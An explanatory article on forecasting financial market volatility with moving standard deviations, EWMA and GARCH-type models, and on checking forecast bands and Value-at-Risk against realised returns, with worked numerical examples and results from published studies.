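# Forecasting Volatility with a Moving Standard Deviation and Checking the Forecast Bands Against What Happened

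## Returns, changing volatility and the one-two-three standard deviation check

Prices in financial markets move more at some times than at others. A share index may change by a few tenths of a percent a day for months and then by two or three percent a day for weeks. Volatility is the size of these moves, usually defined as the standard deviation of returns at a given time. Banks, fund managers and option traders forecast it because the risks they report and the prices they quote depend on it. Nobody can observe volatility directly, even afterwards, so forecasters have to check their forecasts against the returns themselves.

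A simple way to test a volatility model is to count how often later returns fall within one, two and three of its forecast standard deviations. An analyst at an investment management firm described this test in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman printed in his 2017 blog post *Died in the Wool*. The analyst, who tests the models that traders use, concludes that a model predicts volatility adequately if the proportions come out around 68, 95 and 99 percent.

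Gelman answered that interval coverage is a legitimate check of a model's calibration and "should work fine if you have lots of calibration data". For smaller samples, Gelman advised a method based on quantiles, which uses more of the information in each observation. One reader, Dale Lehman, suspected that the three bands assumed normally distributed returns, which Lehman thought unwise because large market moves are more common than a normal distribution allows. Another pointed out that financial data routinely contain movements that a normal model makes nearly impossible. These objections concern the percentage of returns expected within each band. Counting the returns that fall within each band is still a valid check if the analyst knows what percentages to compare the counts with.

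### Returns and the normal benchmark

A return is the change in a price over one period, relative to the price at the start. A share that goes from 100 to 102 has returned 2 percent. Researchers often use the logarithmic return instead, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two prices, here 1.98 percent. The two hardly differ for ordinary daily moves, and logarithmic returns are convenient because the daily values add up to the logarithmic return for the whole stretch.

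Suppose five daily returns are +0.5, −1.5, +1.0, −0.5 and +0.5 percent. Their mean is zero. To get the standard deviation, we first square each return's distance from the mean (0.25, 2.25, 1.00, 0.25 and 0.25) and add the squares to get 4. Dividing by one less than the number of returns gives a variance of 4/4 = 1, and its square root is the standard deviation, 1 percent. Squaring removes the signs, so a fall counts as much as a rise of the same size. It also gives large moves extra weight, so the 1.5 percent fall supplies more than half the sum of squares.

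The standard deviation alone does not determine how many returns lie within a given distance of the mean. For that one needs the whole distribution, and the customary choice is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve whose mean and standard deviation fix it completely. The probability that a normal variable *X* with mean μ and standard deviation σ lands within *k* standard deviations of its mean is the area under the curve between μ − *k*σ and μ + *k*σ:

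$$P(|X-\mu| \le k\sigma) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{erf}(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^x e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

Neither μ nor σ appears on the right-hand side, so the same three probabilities apply to every normal distribution. Weisstein, in *68-95-99.7 Rule*, gives them as 0.682689, 0.954499 and 0.997300 and warns that the rule holds only for the normal distribution.

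Robert Engle (2004) found in his published Nobel lecture, *Risk and Volatility*, that daily returns on the American S&P 500 share index had a mean of 0.03 percent and a standard deviation of 0.94 percent between 1963 and 2003. The last column below applies the same mean and standard deviation to every day.

| Distance from the mean | Normal share inside | Misses expected in 1,000 days | Range for the S&P 500, percent |
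|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 68.27% | 317 | −0.91 to +0.97 |
| 2 standard deviations | 95.45% | 46 | −1.85 to +1.91 |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.73% | 2.7 | −2.79 to +2.85 |

The analyst's 99 percent threshold is looser than the normal benchmark for three standard deviations. It allows 10 misses in 1,000 days, while the normal distribution implies about 3.

### Size is easier to predict than direction

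The last column of the table gives the same range for a quiet week in the mid-1990s as for October 1987, which is an obvious weakness. The oldest mathematical model of prices shares it. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier treated successive price changes as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that depended only on the length of the interval. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, rejected this model, mainly because recorded price changes contain far too many extreme values for it. Mandelbrot also noted that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes—of either sign", while quiet days tend to follow quiet days. He credited this observation, in the case of daily cotton prices, to the economist Hendrik Houthakker. Economists now call the pattern volatility clustering.

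The words "of either sign" matter because the size of a move can be predictable even when its direction is not. For example, if a price moves by 0.5 percent a day in calm months and by 2 percent a day in rough ones, and a fair coin decides each day whether it goes up or down, then a 2 percent rise makes another 2 percent move very likely the next day, but that move is as likely to be a fall as a rise.

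Real returns come close to this. Engle computed the autocorrelations of daily S&P 500 returns since 1990, which are the correlations between each day's value and the value some days earlier. Autocorrelations larger than 0.033 in either direction were significant at the 5 percent level. Almost none of the returns' autocorrelations were that large. Squared returns keep the size of a move and discard its sign, and their autocorrelations were all significant and positive. Engle attributes this to news, which moves prices and arrives in bunches during wars, economic distress, elections and central bank meetings. Traders also need time to work out what a piece of news is worth, and prices can stay unsettled for minutes or days while they do.

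A series whose variance changes from one observation to the next is heteroscedastic. Forecasters had long known of the problem, but their standard models still assumed that the variance of the next forecast error was constant. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, called this assumption implausible and replaced it with a class of processes called ARCH. The values in these processes are uncorrelated over time and have a constant long-run, or unconditional, variance, but their conditional variance, which is the variance of the next value given the recent past, rises and falls. A volatility forecast is an estimate of the square root of the conditional variance. ARCH was first applied to inflation, where the estimated variances rose substantially in the 1970s, but most of its uses have been in finance.

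Mandelbrot would have had a more basic objection to any forecast of this kind. The distributions that the 1963 paper proposed in place of the normal have infinite variance, and in its plot of cotton prices, the average squared change keeps jumping however many days are included. If the variance is infinite, a standard deviation computed from past returns has no finite value to estimate. But the paper also sketches a refined model to account for the clustering, in which the next change has a finite variance given the latest one. ARCH and its descendants assume a finite conditional variance.

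### A band for the next return

A volatility forecast becomes testable once it yields a band, meaning a range that should contain the next return with a stated probability. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2005), in *Volatility Forecasting*, build such a band from a forecast mean μ, a forecast standard deviation σ and a distribution *F* for the standardised return, which is the return less its forecast mean, divided by its forecast standard deviation. A band that should miss with probability *p*, half of it on each side, runs from

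$$\mu + \sigma F^{-1}(p/2) \quad \text{to} \quad \mu + \sigma F^{-1}(1-p/2)$$

where *F*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a normal *F* and *p* = 4.55 percent, the two limits lie two standard deviations either side of the mean. For daily returns the mean matters little. At 0.03 percent against a standard deviation of 0.94, it shifts the S&P 500 band by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

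Statisticians call this range a prediction interval. Many writers, including Engle, call it a confidence interval, but Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers to keep that term for a range around a fixed but unknown parameter, such as a long-run mean. The difference is large for the stock portfolios in the analyst's letter, which return about 0.8 percent a month on average, with a monthly standard deviation of about 4 percent. After 300 months the standard error of the mean is 4/√300, or 0.23 percent, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.3 percent. A band of two standard deviations for next month's return runs from −7.2 to +8.8 percent. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point but barely change the band, because next month's return would still have a standard deviation of about 4 percent even if the analyst knew the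 mean exactly.

A band's nominal coverage is the share of returns it is meant to contain, and its realised coverage is the share of later returns it did contain. A return outside the band is a miss. If the forecaster issues *T* bands of *k* standard deviations, realised coverage is the number of standardised returns between −*k* and +*k*, divided by *T*. Suppose the forecast standard deviation is 0.5 percent on Monday and 2 percent on Thursday, with a mean of zero on both days. A fall of 1.2 percent is 2.4 standard deviations on Monday, which is a miss for the two-standard-deviation band, but only 0.6 standard deviations on Thursday, which is inside it.

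The analyst's procedure is an out-of-sample test, because it sets each band using only data from before the return that will test it. Fitting a model to ten years of returns and then counting how many of those same returns fall within its bands makes the model look more accurate than it is. Chatfield notes that out-of-sample errors typically have a larger variance than the errors left over from fitting, often much larger. The forecaster has to estimate the model's parameters and may have picked the wrong model, and conditions may have changed since the model was fitted. Bands whose width is based only on the fitting errors therefore tend to be too narrow.

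Banks apply the same idea to losses alone. Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability over a set period. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines it in its rules for banks as "a measure of the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. That wording is slightly unfortunate, because the forecast includes losses beyond the VaR. In Engle's example, a currency desk with a one-day 99 percent VaR of $50,000 should lose more than that on one day in a hundred, or about two and a half trading days a year. VaR is the lower edge of a band with no upper edge. For a portfolio tracking the S&P 500 on 24 November 2003, Engle's model forecast a standard deviation of 0.76 percent. One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the VaR was 2.33 × 0.76, or 1.77 percent of the portfolio.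 The market rose that day, so the VaR was not exceeded. Most published work on checking coverage concerns VaR, and its tests work for two-sided bands with little change.

### Scale, timing and shape

The analyst's check tests the scale of the volatility forecast, its timing and the assumed shape of the distribution together, so an error in any of them may explain why realised coverage differs from 68, 95 and 99.7 percent.

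Scale is the general level of the forecasts. Suppose returns are normal and a model follows every rise and fall in volatility, but its forecasts are always 20 percent too low. Its one-, two- and three-standard-deviation bands then reach only 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 true standard deviations and contain about 58, 89 and 98.4 percent of returns. All three percentages are too low, and multiplying every forecast by 1.25 corrects them.

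Timing is whether the forecast is high on the days when volatility is high. Suppose returns are normal, with a true standard deviation of 0.5 percent on half of all days and 1.5 percent on the other half, and a forecaster issues the same band of plus or minus 2.47 percent every day. The band practically never misses on calm days and misses 10 percent of the time on rough days. Overall coverage is the stated 95 percent, although the band is far too wide on calm days and too narrow on rough days, when its user needs it most. A count of misses over the whole period measures only their overall rate. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) accordingly treats that rate and the independence of misses from one another as separate properties of a VaR forecast, with separate tests.

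Shape is the distribution of the standardised returns, the *F* in the formula for the band. If a price rises or falls by exactly 1 percent each day with equal chances, its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent. A volatility forecast of 1 percent is then correct, but 100 percent of returns lie within one standard deviation, because each falls on the edge of the band. An analyst who expected 68 percent, as under a normal distribution, would wrongly reject the forecast.

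Real markets don't behave like that, but the shape of the return distribution still matters. Engle drew bands of three standard deviations around S&P 500 returns from 1963 to 2003, using a model that updates its forecast every day. Over 10,667 days, returns fell outside the bands 75 times, compared with the 29 misses a normal distribution implies. Engle attributed the excess to extreme returns that the normal distribution does not allow for, though forecasts that were too low on some of those days would also have added to the count. Coverage was 99.3 percent, which is above the analyst's mark of 99 percent even though there were more than two and a half times as many misses as a normal distribution implies.

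## How a moving standard deviation forecasts volatility

Engle's model for the S&P 500 has several parameters, which a computer has to estimate from past returns. A moving standard deviation is much simpler. The forecaster computes the standard deviation of the latest *n* daily returns and uses it as the forecast for tomorrow. A day later the newest return comes in, the oldest drops out, and the forecaster repeats the calculation. If $r_t$ is the return on day *t* and $\bar r$ is the mean of the latest *n* returns, the forecast for day *t* + 1 is

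$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(r_{t-i}-\bar r)^2}$$

The formula uses only returns up to day *t*, so its bands are out-of-sample. It gives the latest *n* days equal weight and excludes earlier days. In effect, the forecaster assumes that tomorrow's variance will equal the average over those *n* days.

### Leaving out the mean

With daily data, forecasters often assume that the mean return is zero and simply average the squared returns:

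$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}r_{t-i}^2}$$

The divisor is now *n* because *n* − 1 corrected for estimating the mean from the same returns. The five returns in the earlier example were +0.5, −1.5, +1.0, −0.5 and +0.5 percent. Their squares add up to 4, so the forecast for the sixth day is √(4/5), or 0.89 percent. If the sixth return is +2 percent, its square of 4 replaces the 0.25 from the first day. The sum rises to 7.75, and the forecast for the seventh day rises to 1.24 percent.

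Dropping the mean barely changes the estimate because the mean daily return is tiny next to the daily moves. Danielsson (2025), in *Univariate Volatility Modelling*, gives an example with a mean daily return of 0.01 percent and a standard deviation of 1.25 percent. Leaving out the mean adds its square to the variance, which raises Engle's S&P 500 standard deviation only from 0.94 to 0.9405 percent.

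Leaving the sample mean out of the calculation can even improve the forecast. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, explains that the true mean of most financial series is close to zero, while estimates of it are noisy. In a 20-day window with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, the sample mean has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 percent. If the true mean is 0.03 percent, zero is therefore usually a much closer estimate than the sample mean.

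Ignoring the mean stops working over longer periods. The mathbabe blog post *Measuring historical volatility* (2011) recommends keeping the mean for quarterly or annual returns. The mean grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. With Engle's daily figures, a year's return would have a mean of about 7.6 percent and a standard deviation of about 15 percent, and ignoring the mean would inflate the estimated standard deviation by 12 percent.

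### How long a window

The forecaster still has to choose *n*, and the choice is a trade-off between noise and delay.

A standard deviation computed from few returns is noisy even when volatility never changes. If returns are normal with mean zero and variance σ², a squared return has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of √2 σ². An average of *n* independent squared returns has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*) σ². Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the relative standard error of the volatility forecast is

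$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

The standard error of the volatility estimate is 16 percent of the true volatility with a 20-day window and 4.5 percent with a 250-day window. If a 20-day forecast is one standard error too low, its two-standard-deviation band reaches only about 1.7 true standard deviations and contains 91 percent of normal returns instead of 95.

Fat tails make the estimate noisier because a few very large squared deviations dominate the average. The general formula for the relative standard error is √((κ − 1)/(4*n*)), where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which reduces the formula to 1/√(2*n*). With a kurtosis of 6, the relative standard error is 25 percent at 20 days and 7 percent at 250.

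A long window reduces the noise in the forecast but reacts late. Suppose the true standard deviation doubles overnight from 1 to 2 percent and stays there. On average, a 20-day window reaches the new level after 20 days. By then, a 250-day window still holds 230 calm days, and its forecast is about √((230 × 1 + 20 × 4)/250), or 1.11 percent. Its two-standard-deviation band then contains only about 73 percent of normally distributed returns, and the forecast needs most of a year to catch up. When volatility falls again, the bands stay too wide for months.

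Advice on choosing *n* is therefore imprecise. The mathbabe post suggests basing it on how long the market takes to settle after a big event, and gives a sensible range as a week to four months. Danielsson thinks the equally weighted average generally performs "quite badly", partly because the forecasts depend so much on the window length.

### Exponential weights

Equal weighting has another awkward consequence. A large return counts in full for *n* days and then vanishes from the calculation overnight. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, makes its influence fade gradually. Each squared return gets a fixed fraction λ of the weight of the next newer one:

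$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\lambda^i r^2_{t-i} = \lambda\hat\sigma^2_t + (1-\lambda)r_t^2$$

People use the right-hand form. The new variance is λ times the old variance plus (1 − λ) times the latest squared return, so a forecaster only has to store one number per asset.

J.P. Morgan made this method a standard. In October 1994 its risk management group published its internal methodology, RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document, along with free volatility and correlation data for about twenty markets. Mina and Xiao (2001), in *Return to RiskMetrics*, report that about 100,000 printed copies of the various editions had been distributed by then. They reduce the model to two assumptions, normally distributed returns and EWMA volatilities.

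J.P. Morgan set λ at 0.94 for daily data. V-Lab's *EWMA Covariance*, a page on New York University's volatility site, uses the same value. The latest squared return then has a weight of 6 percent, and the one before it has 5.64 percent. The weight halves about every 11 days, and the latest 75 days account for 99 percent of the total.

To compare this with an ordinary window, one can ask which *n* gives the same amount of noise. For independent returns the noise depends on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/*n* for equal weights and (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) for exponential ones, so the equivalent window is

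$$n = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.94, EWMA is about as noisy as an equally weighted window of 32 days, with a relative standard error of 12 percent for normal returns. The average age of the data is also the same, about 17 days. EWMA therefore has the same trade-off between noise and delay, but it puts more weight on the last two weeks and spreads a little over days older than the window.

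### A single fall of 5 percent

The difference is clearest after one extreme day. Suppose a price has moved exactly 1 percent every day, up or down, so every method forecasts 1 percent. The price then falls 5 percent in one day and goes back to moving 1 percent a day.

Suppose an asset's price moves 1 percent up or down each day, then falls 5 percent in one day. A 20-day window now holds 19 squared returns of 1 and one of 25, so the forecast rises from 1 percent to √(44/20), or 1.48 percent. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) variance becomes 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, for a forecast of 1.56 percent. With a 250-day window, the forecast rises only to 1.05 percent.

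| Ordinary days since the fall | 20-day window | EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 250-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.48% | 1.56% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.48% | 1.33% | 1.05% |
| 19 | 1.48% | 1.20% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 1.00% | 1.19% | 1.05% |
| 40 | 1.00% | 1.06% | 1.05% |

The 20-day forecast drops by a third between the nineteenth and the twentieth day only because the fall has left the window. This narrows a two-standard-deviation band from ±2.97 to ±2.00 percent. An analyst who sees such a sudden change in a chart of moving volatility should check which return has just left the window before looking for news.

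All three methods put the fall at five standard deviations because they can respond to a large move only after it has happened. In the example, the fall was isolated, so every forecast above 1 percent was too high. If it had started a stretch of 2 percent days, the forecasts of 1.48 and 1.56 percent would have been too low. Volatility clustering makes some increase in the forecast sensible but doesn't determine its size, which depends on λ.

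### Choosing λ

J.P. Morgan chose its values of λ by minimising the average squared forecast error over a large number of series. It recommended 0.94 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.97 for forecasts one month ahead, both using daily returns. A single λ for all assets may fit none of them perfectly, but it keeps the arithmetic simple and guarantees that a portfolio's forecast variances and correlations are consistent with one another.

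*Asset volatility forecasting* (Araneda, 2021) repeated the exercise for 22 large American companies between 2000 and 2020. It tested 99 values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.99, on forecasts of every variance and covariance among the shares. For one day ahead the best value was 0.89, equivalent to a 17-day window, but its forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those with 0.94. The best λ rose with the horizon, to 0.92 for a week, 0.95 for two weeks and 0.98 for a month. At one month the RiskMetrics value of 0.97 came second, with a mean squared error of 0.01489 against 0.01486 for the best value. Errors change so little around the best λ that a forecaster gains almost nothing by fine-tuning it.

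Araneda also tried changing λ every day, each time using the value that would have worked best the day before. This cut the mean squared error by 14 percent at the weekly horizon and 24 percent at the monthly one, but did not help one day ahead. The gains may come from using returns that a forecaster would not yet have. As the paper describes the procedure, the λ for a 21-day period comes from the realised volatility of the 21 days ending one day earlier, so the two periods share 20 days of returns that are still unknown when the forecast is made. One-day periods do not overlap, which would explain why the method did not help at that horizon.

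Bollen (2014), in *What should the value of lambda be …?*, tested the RiskMetrics λ of 0.97 on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1957 to 2013 and found it "far from optimal". The best values averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 in out-of-sample tests, depending on the measure of error. RiskMetrics meant 0.97 for daily returns, where it is equivalent to a window of 66 days. With monthly returns it is equivalent to 66 months, or five and a half years, and such a slow average could be expected to do poorly. The result is a good reason not to move a λ from one data frequency to another, but it is little evidence against the original recommendation.

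Bollen also re-estimated λ on each successive 36-month period and found that it varied widely, mostly between 0.4 and 1. He concluded that forecasters should estimate λ from recent data. Some of the variation must be noise, though, because 36 months is a short record for estimating anything about volatility.

### From one day to longer periods

Banks often need volatility over ten days, and option traders quote it per year. The usual conversion multiplies the daily standard deviation by the square root of the number of days. Daily logarithmic returns add up over time, and if they are uncorrelated, so do their variances. If each of *h* days has the same variance σ², the total variance is *h*σ² and the standard deviation is √*h* σ. Engle's daily 0.94 percent becomes 3.0 percent over ten days and 14.9 percent over a trading year of 252 days.

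Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, explain that scaling daily volatility by the square root of time requires daily returns to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Volatility clustering violates this assumption. They simulated returns from a GARCH model, in which variance tends back to a long-run level, with parameters typical of daily data. Scaled 90-day volatilities were right on average but swung far more than the true 90-day volatilities. They add that nobody can defend the scaled figures as conservative, because the figures are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

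The same parameters imply that any gap between the variance and its long-run level shrinks by 5 percent a day on average. Suppose the long-run standard deviation is 1 percent a day and tomorrow's forecast is 2 percent. Scaling gives 2 × √90, or 19 percent, for the next 90 days. Adding up the expected daily variances and taking the square root gives only 12 percent, because most of the turbulence should pass within a few weeks. If tomorrow's forecast is 0.6 percent, scaling gives 5.7 percent and the daily sum gives 8.8 percent. The error is much smaller over ten days, where scaling the 2 percent forecast gives 6.3 percent and the daily sum gives 5.8 percent.

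EWMA has no long-run level to return to. As Araneda points out, it forecasts the same variance for every later day as for tomorrow, so the square-root rule follows from the method. Scaling an EWMA forecast to three months is therefore consistent with the method, but it assumes that today's conditions will last that long.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead current volatility helps predict future volatility. Christoffersen and colleagues examined 6,327 daily values of the Dow Jones Composite share index from 1974 to 1998. They set constant bands of two standard deviations for returns over one to twenty days and checked whether the misses, meaning returns outside the bands, clustered in time, as they should if volatility is predictable. They found clear evidence of predictability up to a week ahead, mixed evidence at two to three weeks and none beyond that. They found much the same for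 shares, bonds and currencies in four countries. However, 6,327 days contain only about 316 separate 20-day periods, and a two-standard-deviation band would miss in perhaps 15 of them. With so few misses, the test could easily fail to detect some remaining predictability.

### Twelve methods on 1,000 currency portfolios

In an early comparison of these forecasts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Hendricks tested twelve ways of computing a one-day VaR. Five used equally weighted standard deviations over 50, 125, 250, 500 and 1,250 days, and three used EWMA with λ at 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. All eight assumed a zero mean and a normal distribution, so their 99 percent VaR was 2.33 forecast standard deviations. The other four used historical simulation, which takes the VaR directly from the ranked past returns without computing a standard deviation.

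Hendricks applied them to 1,000 random portfolios of eight currencies against the dollar, with positions of up to $100 million in either direction. The exchange rates ran from January 1978 to January 1995. The longest windows used 1,250 days of history, so the daily forecasts covered about twelve years, from 1983 to 1994. For each portfolio and method, Hendricks counted how often the loss stayed within the VaR, then calculated the factor by which the 99 percent VaR would have to be multiplied to cover exactly 99 percent of outcomes.

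The last column below is the correlation between the 99 percent VaR and the size of the next day's gain or loss. It measures how well each method followed changes in risk. Even a perfect forecast of risk would score well below 1, because a single day's move is mostly chance.

| Method | Coverage, target 95% | Coverage, target 99% | Factor needed for 99% | Correlation with size of next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
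| 50-day window | 94.8% | 98.3% | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 125-day window | 95.1% | 98.4% | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 250-day window | 95.3% | 98.4% | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 500-day window | 95.4% | 98.4% | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 1,250-day window | 95.4% | 98.5% | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 94.7% | 98.2% | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.97 | 95.0% | 98.4% | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.99 | 95.4% | 98.5% | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| Historical simulation, 125 days | 94.4% | 98.3% | 1.14 | 0.12 |
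| Historical simulation, 250 days | 94.9% | 98.7% | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 94.8% | 98.8% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Historical simulation, 1,250 days | 95.1% | 99.0% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At the 95 percent level, every method's average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. At the 99 percent level, only the longest historical simulation reached the target, and the others covered between 98.2 and 98.8 percent. Coverage of 98.4 percent means four misses in a 250-day year instead of the expected 2.5. Most methods needed a VaR 10 to 15 percent larger to reach 99 percent coverage. Under a normal distribution, going from 98.4 to 99 percent would require a VaR only 8 percent larger, and Hendricks attributes the difference to fat tails.

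Coverage is nearly the same for a 50-day window and a 1,250-day one, but the correlations differ greatly. The 1,250-day methods gave almost no indication of whether the next day would be calm or rough, yet one of them had the best coverage. EWMA with λ at 0.94 or 0.97 followed the changes best. Some of the difference that overall coverage hides shows up when the twelve years are split into four three-year periods. The 500-day window, with a target of 95 percent, covered 94.6 percent of outcomes in 1983–85, 96.3 in 1986–88, 94.7 in 1989–91 and 95.8 in 1992–94. EWMA with λ at 0.97 covered 95.0 percent in every period.

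More responsive VaR estimates change more from day to day, which is a drawback for anyone who uses them to set trading limits. With λ at 0.94, the standard deviation of the daily change in VaR was nearly 6 percent of its level, against about 3 percent for the 50-day window and a tenth of a percent for the 1,250-day window. Methods with similar averages also disagreed on particular days, and Hendricks found that differences of 30 to 50 percent between two methods for the same portfolio were not uncommon.

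Hendricks then asked which method would give the smallest average VaR if each were rescaled to have exactly the right coverage. With λ at 0.97, EWMA gave a 99 percent VaR that was, on average, 4 percent below the mean for all twelve methods. This favours EWMA only slightly, and a forecaster would have had to know the scaling factor in advance. Losses could still go well beyond the VaR with every method. The largest 1 percent of losses, measured relative to the VaR for the day, typically exceeded it by 30 to 40 percent, and the worst in twelve years was usually about two and a half times the VaR.

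Hendricks warns against applying these historical exchange-rate results to other assets or periods. The euro has since replaced four of the eight currencies. The portfolios contained no options, whose values do not move in proportion to exchange rates. All 1,000 portfolios combined the same eight series over the same years, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. For this reason, Hendricks did not use them to accept or reject any of the methods statistically.

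## Other ways to forecast variance, and how to tell which is better

Other methods use information that a moving standard deviation ignores, such as the signs of returns, how prices move between one close and the next, and the level volatility usually returns to. Comparing the methods is difficult because forecasters can't observe a day's true volatility, even afterward.

### GARCH and its long-run level

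Engle's ARCH processes made the variance depend on recent squared returns. In 1986 the economist Tim Bollerslev added the previous day's variance to the equation, and the result, generalised ARCH or GARCH, became the standard volatility model. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), has one squared return and one earlier variance. With a mean return of zero, the forecast is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta\hat\sigma_t^2$$

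The constant ω is added to every day's forecast. The coefficient α is the weight on today's squared return, so it controls how sharply the forecast reacts to a surprise. The coefficient β is the weight on the variance forecast for today, which reflects all earlier returns. None of the three may be negative, because the variance could then fall below zero.

If α + β is less than 1, the variance has a long-run level *V* = ω/(1 − α − β), and the equation becomes a weighted average:

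$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = (1-\alpha-\beta)V + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta\hat\sigma_t^2$$

With α = 0.08, β = 0.90 and a long-run standard deviation of 1 percent, ω is 0.02. If the price has been moving by 1 percent a day and then falls by 5 percent, the new variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92. The forecast standard deviation is 1.71 percent, compared with 1.56 percent for EWMA after the same fall.

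EWMA is the special case of GARCH in which ω is zero, α is 1 − λ and β is λ. The weights α and β then add up to 1 and leave nothing for *V*, so the forecast has no level to return to. Andersen and colleagues regard moving averages as filters that estimate current volatility from the data, and users assume that future volatility will equal that estimate. They regard GARCH as a model of how returns arise, so the best forecast for any later day follows from its equation.

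To forecast the day after tomorrow, one needs tomorrow's squared return. Its expected value is tomorrow's variance forecast, and putting that into the equation shrinks the gap between the forecast and *V* by a factor of α + β. Repeating the step gives the variance forecast for *h* days ahead:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+h} = V + (\alpha+\beta)^{h-1}\left(\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}-V\right)$$

The sum α + β is the model's persistence. At 0.98, half the gap between the forecast variance and its long-run level closes in ln 0.5/ln 0.98, or about 34 trading days. If tomorrow's forecast standard deviation is 2 percent and the long-run level is 1 percent, the forecast is 1.6 percent for a day 34 days later and 1.3 percent for one 68 days later. The half-life of the gap is 14 days at a persistence of 0.95 and 69 days at 0.99, so a small estimation error that hardly affects tomorrow's forecast can greatly change the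 forecast for the next quarter.

A forecast can come down faster than this if the market turns out to be calm. If the price goes back to moving exactly 1 percent a day after the 5 percent fall, the gap shrinks by 10 percent a day, and the one-day forecast drops to 1.29 percent after ten days. On the evening of the fall, we should expect the slower rate, because more large moves are likely.

Forecasters usually estimate ω, α and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that give the observed returns the highest probability density. If standardised returns are normal, this amounts to minimising the sum over all days of

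$$\ln\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{r_t^2}{\hat\sigma_t^2}$$

The first term rises when a forecast is too high, and the second rises when it is too low. Chang (2025), in *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index*, rejected normality for that index but used the same expression because the estimates still approach the true parameters with enough data.

GARCH has a weakness at long horizons because it assumes the effect of a shock fades by a constant percentage each day, while the autocorrelations of squared and absolute returns fade more slowly over long lags. One remedy is the component GARCH model, which lets the long-run level of variance drift. Andersen and colleagues calibrated several models to the same simulated volatilities and found that the effect of a shock in component GARCH stayed close to that in a long-memory model for about 125 days.

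### When falls matter more than rises

GARCH(1,1) and every moving standard deviation treat a 2 percent fall and a 2 percent rise alike, because the two have the same square. But the volatility of share indices rises more after a fall than after a rise of the same size, and individual shares show the same asymmetry more weakly.

Economists call this the leverage effect. A fall in a company's share price makes its debt larger relative to its equity, which makes the shares riskier. Andersen and colleagues write that economists now widely agree that debt alone cannot explain the size of the effect. A rival explanation, volatility feedback, is that an expected rise in volatility causes the price to fall. Investors who expect more volatility demand a higher return for holding shares, and the price has to fall at once to provide it.

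The GJR model, named after Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, who published it in 1993, adds a term that applies only after a fall:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + (\alpha + \gamma I_t)r_t^2 + \beta\hat\sigma_t^2$$

*I* is 1 if today's return is negative and 0 otherwise. With ω = 0.02, α = 0.03, γ = 0.10 and β = 0.90, and a forecast of 1 percent for today, a 2 percent fall raises tomorrow's forecast to 1.20 percent, while a 2 percent rise raises it only to 1.02 percent. The symmetric model above gives 1.11 percent in both cases. If returns are symmetric, the γ term applies to half of the expected squared return, so persistence is α + γ/2 + β, again 0.98.

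Daniel Nelson's exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, of 1991 models the logarithm of the variance. In Chang's notation, apart from the dates,

$$\ln\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \beta(\ln\hat\sigma_t^2-\omega) + \tau_1 z_t + \tau_2\left(|z_t| - E|z_t|\right)$$

where *z* is the standardised return. A negative τ₁ means that falls raise volatility more than rises do. A variance computed from its logarithm is always positive, so the coefficients need no restrictions on their signs. The drawback is that forecasts of the variance several days ahead generally require simulation, while the GJR model has a formula almost identical to the one for GARCH.

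### Using prices from within the day

A share can swing by 3 percent between morning and afternoon and close where it started. Its daily return is then zero, and every method so far would record a perfectly calm day. Realised variance picks up the movement by adding up the squared returns over short intervals within the day:

$$RV_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}^2$$

American shares trade for six and a half hours a day, which gives 78 five-minute returns. If volatility is constant during the day and the returns are normal, a volatility estimate computed from these 78 returns has a relative standard error of 1/√(2 × 78), or 8 percent. A moving standard deviation would need 78 days of daily returns to be as precise, and those returns would be almost two months old on average.

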